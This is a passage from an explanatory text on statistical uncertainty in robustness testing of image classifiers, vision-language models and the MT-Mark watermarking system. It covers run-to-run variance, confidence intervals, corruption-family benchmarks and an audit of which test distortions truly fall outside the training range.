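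| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The performance of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would be robust, so it can't be used to select them. Any two copies also disagreed on 16% of clean images. By comparison, shifting an image by one pixel changed a ResNet-50's prediction about 6% of the time in the tests described earlier.

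The reported gain from a robustness method can vary considerably between training runs. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists eight runs of its method with ResNet-18. Accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, compared with 32.9% for the baseline, while clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%. All eight runs beat the baseline figure, so the improvement is probably real, but a paper with a single run could have reported a gain of 1.3 points or one of 4.7.

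Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add this variation to the usual margin of error. If a method's score varies between runs with standard deviation δ, the standard error of the difference between single runs of methods A and B is

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{images}}^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2}$$

With δ = 1 point for both methods, SE is at least 1.41 points, even with unlimited test images. If A then beats B by one point, B still has a 24% chance of being the better method. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that differences of about one point are unreliable at any test-set size, and that a safe claim needs a difference of more than three points.

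Their value of δ comes from medical imaging studies with at most a few hundred test images, and they expect less variation on larger test sets. The pixelation results suggest that this isn't always true. With δ = 2.4 points, single runs of two methods must differ by about 5.6 points to reduce the chance of picking the wrong method to 5%. Averaging five runs of each method lowers the required difference to 2.5 points.

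### Uncertainty over images

Suppose a perturbation changes the prediction on 100 of 1,000 test images. The prediction-change rate is 10%, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{1000}} = 0.0095$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or ±1.9 points, so the rate on similar images is probably between 8% and 12%.

The formula fails for very small rates. If no prediction changes on 1,000 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 0.37%. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which Taori and colleagues use for their accuracies, avoid this problem because they come from the exact binomial distribution.

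Exact calculations also show how many images a strict tolerance requires. A tester who claims that the output moves by less than 0.01 for 99% of photographs needs 299 photographs without a violation, or 1,000 with at most four, to support the claim with 95% confidence.

Drawing more noise for the same images narrows the margin of error less than the formula implies, because instability tends to concentrate in a minority of images. Ten draws for each of 1,000 images give 10,000 predictions, for which the formula gives a margin of ±0.6 points. But if the same 100 images change under every draw, the extra draws add no information about images outside the sample, and the margin is still ±1.9 points. The tester should first compute a rate for each image, then treat the images, not the draws, as the sample.

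Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose network A changes its prediction on 120 of 1,000 images and network B on 100. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 2 ± 2.7 points, which could be chance. But if 80 images affect both networks, 40 affect only A and 20 affect only B. Only these 60 images distinguish the networks, and the margin shrinks to ±1.5 points, so B is probably more stable.

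### Uncertainty over families

More images and more training runs cannot answer how a network will do on *other* corruptions. For that question, each family is one observation. ImageNet-C-bar, the benchmark whose corruptions Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, has ten. The table shows error rates for a standard ResNet-50 and for one trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in random squares:

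| Corruption | Standard | Patch Gaussian | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 68.6% | 60.3% | 8.3 |
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 82.1% | 2.6 |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 76.7% | 2.3 |
| Checkerboard | 49.4% | 48.5% | 0.9 |
| Caustic refraction | 42.8% | 42.1% | 0.7 |
| Sparkles | 32.4% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| Inverse sparkles | 76.7% | 76.5% | 0.2 |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 34.6% | −0.3 |
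| Brown noise | 37.5% | 38.9% | −1.4 |
| Plasma noise | 71.7% | 74.1% | −2.4 |

The average gain is 1.1 points. The ten gains have a standard deviation of 2.9, so the standard error of their average is 2.9/√10 = 0.9. For ten observations, the t distribution gives a 95% interval that extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, from −1.0 to 3.2 points, which includes zero.

The result is very different when uncertainty is measured across training runs. Mintun and colleagues trained each network five times, and the average errors had standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 points. The standard error of the gain across runs is therefore only 0.2 points. Patch Gaussian does help on average across these ten corruptions, but the results don't establish that it helps on unfamiliar corruptions in general. Most of the gain comes from one corruption, blue noise sample, where Patch Gaussian's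 results also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

An interval that includes zero is not evidence that a method has no effect. AugMix lowered the error by 5.3 points on average and helped on eight of the ten corruptions, yet its interval, calculated in the same way, runs from −0.6 to 11.1. It includes zero because a single gain of 25.4 points, on blue noise sample, raises the spread as well as the average. With so few families, the individual results are more informative than the average or its interval.

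The interval also assumes that the families are a random sample of the corruptions a network might meet, but Mintun and colleagues chose them deliberately, and nobody has a complete list of possible corruptions to sample from. The calculation is best read as a warning about how much the average could change with another ten families of the same sort.

### What an average hides in vision-language models

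*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports results in a way that makes rare, severe failures visible. It tests 11 open-weight vision-language models, nine of them in the main comparison, on 49 types of image change in 133 settings. Forty-two types have low, middle and high severity levels, and the other seven, such as mirror images, are either on or off. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which rely more on specialist knowledge and reasoning.

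Most changes did little harm on MMBench, but a few lowered scores sharply. Heavy JPEG compression lowered scores by less than one point in the Qwen and InternVL families. Frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1 points on average, even at its lowest severity. Scores fell by 23 to 29 points under strong elastic distortion, depending on the model, and by 26 to 34 when the image was enlarged sixfold. The last result is surprising because enlargement should remove little information. Saxena and colleagues suggest that resampling disturbs the patches into which the models divide an image, but they did not test this.

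On MMBench, neither 30° rotation nor Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 was among the five most damaging high-severity changes for any of the nine models. On MMMU-Pro, 30° rotation was among the five for only one model, Molmo2-8B, and lowered its score by 3.4 points. A developer who tested only noise and rotation would have missed the models' worst weaknesses.

Saxena and colleagues use four measures to describe such failures. The worst-case drop is the largest loss of accuracy over all 133 settings, and the severe-failure rate is the share of settings that lower accuracy by more than a tenth of clean accuracy. The other two are the largest drop among the 42 low-severity settings and the share of those settings that lower accuracy by at most one point. The table gives MMBench results for four models, with an average drop calculated from the published scores.

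| Model | Average drop | Worst-case drop | Severe-failure rate | Largest drop at low severity | Low-severity settings costing at most 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.7 | 29.4 | 3.8% | 6.1 | 88.1% |
| Molmo2-8B | 2.1 | 33.9 | 4.5% | 6.3 | 90.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.8 | 32.1 | 8.3% | 10.7 | 69.0% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 3.5 | 30.5 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 64.3% |

Of the nine models, Molmo2-8B had one of the smallest average drops but the largest worst-case drop. A developer whose software enlarges images before passing them to the model would care only about the worst-case drop.

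This "worst case" is the worst single setting, averaged over all questions, with one fixed random draw per image. An adversary who could pick a different setting for each image would do at least as much damage and probably more.

In 30% of the MMBench sweeps and 56% of those on MMMU-Pro, a weaker version of a change did more damage than the next stronger one. Saxena and colleagues argue that, because they fixed the random draws, these reversals reflect true model behaviour. Fixing the draws makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from using only a few hundred questions. On MMBench, low-severity changes turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. The standard error of the net change for one model and setting is then about 0.6 points, so many small reversals could be due to chance.

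The reversal for frosted-glass blur is probably real, because the two largest model families both show it. As severity rose, the drop shrank from 7.0 to 4.1 points in the Qwen family and from 9.8 to 7.1 in the InternVL family. But stronger changes generally did more damage. Drops of more than ten points occurred in 2 of 378 combinations of model and change at low severity, 9 at middle severity and 38 at high severity.

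Counting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately also reveals instability that is not visible in average accuracy. At low severity on MMBench, average accuracy fell by only about 0.7 points, although nearly 3% of answers changed between right and wrong. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also notes that a model can keep the correct answer while the scores supporting it weaken, and that some apparent corrections of wrong answers are unstable.

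Removing the image altogether is a good way to check whether a vision-language model seems invariant because it makes little use of the image. Doing so lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B lost just 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and about three-quarters of the image changes slightly improved its score there. Its apparent stability on that benchmark mostly reflects how little it uses the images.

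Some of the large drops may not be failures of invariance. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points and mirroring them lowered scores by 6.9, but a mirror image swaps left and right and reverses any writing, so the correct answer may change. Before using such a change in a test, testers should check on a sample of questions that people still give the original answer. Like the earlier tests of vision-language models, this benchmark cannot show whether augmentation contributed to the models' stability.

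### An audit of MT-Mark

MT-Mark, an image-watermarking system, is a good case for applying these rules because Ge and colleagues claim it is robust to a wide range of distortions after training on only affine transforms and Gaussian noise. One network hides a random 128-bit message in an image, and another reads it back after the image is distorted. The claim is about an output, the recovered message, and the measure is bit accuracy, the share of bits recovered correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

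Each training picture underwent a random rotation of up to 90° in either direction, a shift of up to 0.3 (presumably of the image size), a scaling between 0.8 and 1.2, and a shear of up to 30°. It also received noise with σ = 0.04, before or after the affine transform at random. Ge and colleagues then tested 24 distortions and called all of them out-of-distribution except the affine transform and Gaussian noise. Comparing the test settings with the training ranges gives a more mixed picture:

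| Test distortion | Bit accuracy | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Affine transform | 98.75% | New draws, apparently within the trained range |
| Rotation by 30° to 60° | 98.99% | New draws within the trained range |
| Scaling by 0.3 to 1.8 | 100% | Extends beyond the trained range |
| Cropping | 97.63% | Much like scaling and shifting beyond the trained range |
| Random erasing | 99.78% | New family, but training also leaves large gaps |
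| Blurs and smoothing filters | 100% | New family; interpolation produces a much weaker blur |
| Mirror image | 99.99% | New, and impossible to build from the training transforms |

The rotation test is effectively in-distribution. Erasing is also less novel than it looks, because a training shift of 0.3 in both directions pushes 1 − 0.7² = 51% of a picture out of the frame. If the erasing test's setting of 0.1 means a tenth of the picture, the reader has already learned to handle much larger losses. The Gaussian noise test uses σ = 6, presumably in brightness steps out of 255. That is about 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is weaker than the training noise if the training value of σ = 0.04 refers to the same scale.

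The mirror-image result is much stronger evidence of transfer. A mirror image is mathematically an affine transform, but no combination of rotations, shifts, positive scalings and shears can produce one. Several other systems dropped to near 50% on this test.

The blurs are also much stronger than any blur in training. However, the reader examines each picture at full, half and quarter size, and a filter seven pixels wide covers less than two pixels at quarter size, so the network's design may explain this result better than the training distortions do. Ge and colleagues attribute the system's robustness mainly to its design.

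The remaining tests include changes of hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, which alter many pixels together and so differ most clearly from both training distortions. Others are more similar to noise, such as reducing each colour value to six bits, which moves it by only a few brightness steps. This classification is a judgement, because nobody has measured these similarities for MT-Mark. Computing the minimal sample distance could test it.

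To attribute the robustness to augmentation, one needs the same system without it. Ge and colleagues provide this comparison, but only for one "combined" test whose contents they don't define:

| Distortions used in training | Bit accuracy on the combined test |
|---|---|
| None | 72.2% |
| Gaussian noise only | 81.7% |
| Affine transforms only | 83.1% |
| Both | 99.1% |
| All distortions | 98.9% |

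Training on both distortions clearly helped, by more than the sum of the two separate gains. But if the combined test includes rotation and noise, much of the gain is stability under the training perturbations. To establish transfer, Ge and colleagues would need to list the undistorted training run's results for each distortion family, with contrast and hue separate from rotation. The 0.2-point difference between the last two rows is too small to interpret without several training runs, especially since the full system scores 99.4% in another of the paper's comparisons on combined distortions.

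The tolerance also matters, even when bit accuracy is high. A bit accuracy of 98.99% means an average of 1.3 wrong bits per message. If errors were independent, only 27% of the rotated pictures would return a perfect message. The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster in difficult pictures, and an error-correcting code could repair a few wrong bits. But users can't determine from average bit accuracy how many pictures lose their watermark.

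Ge and colleagues claim in their conclusion robustness to semantic editing, which changes the content of a picture, and to turning a picture into a video, but they present no results for either. Their robustness tests also average over settings chosen in advance. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can instead try many rotations, crops and colour changes on the same picture and keep whichever one destroys the message. The experiments do not measure how often that would succeed.
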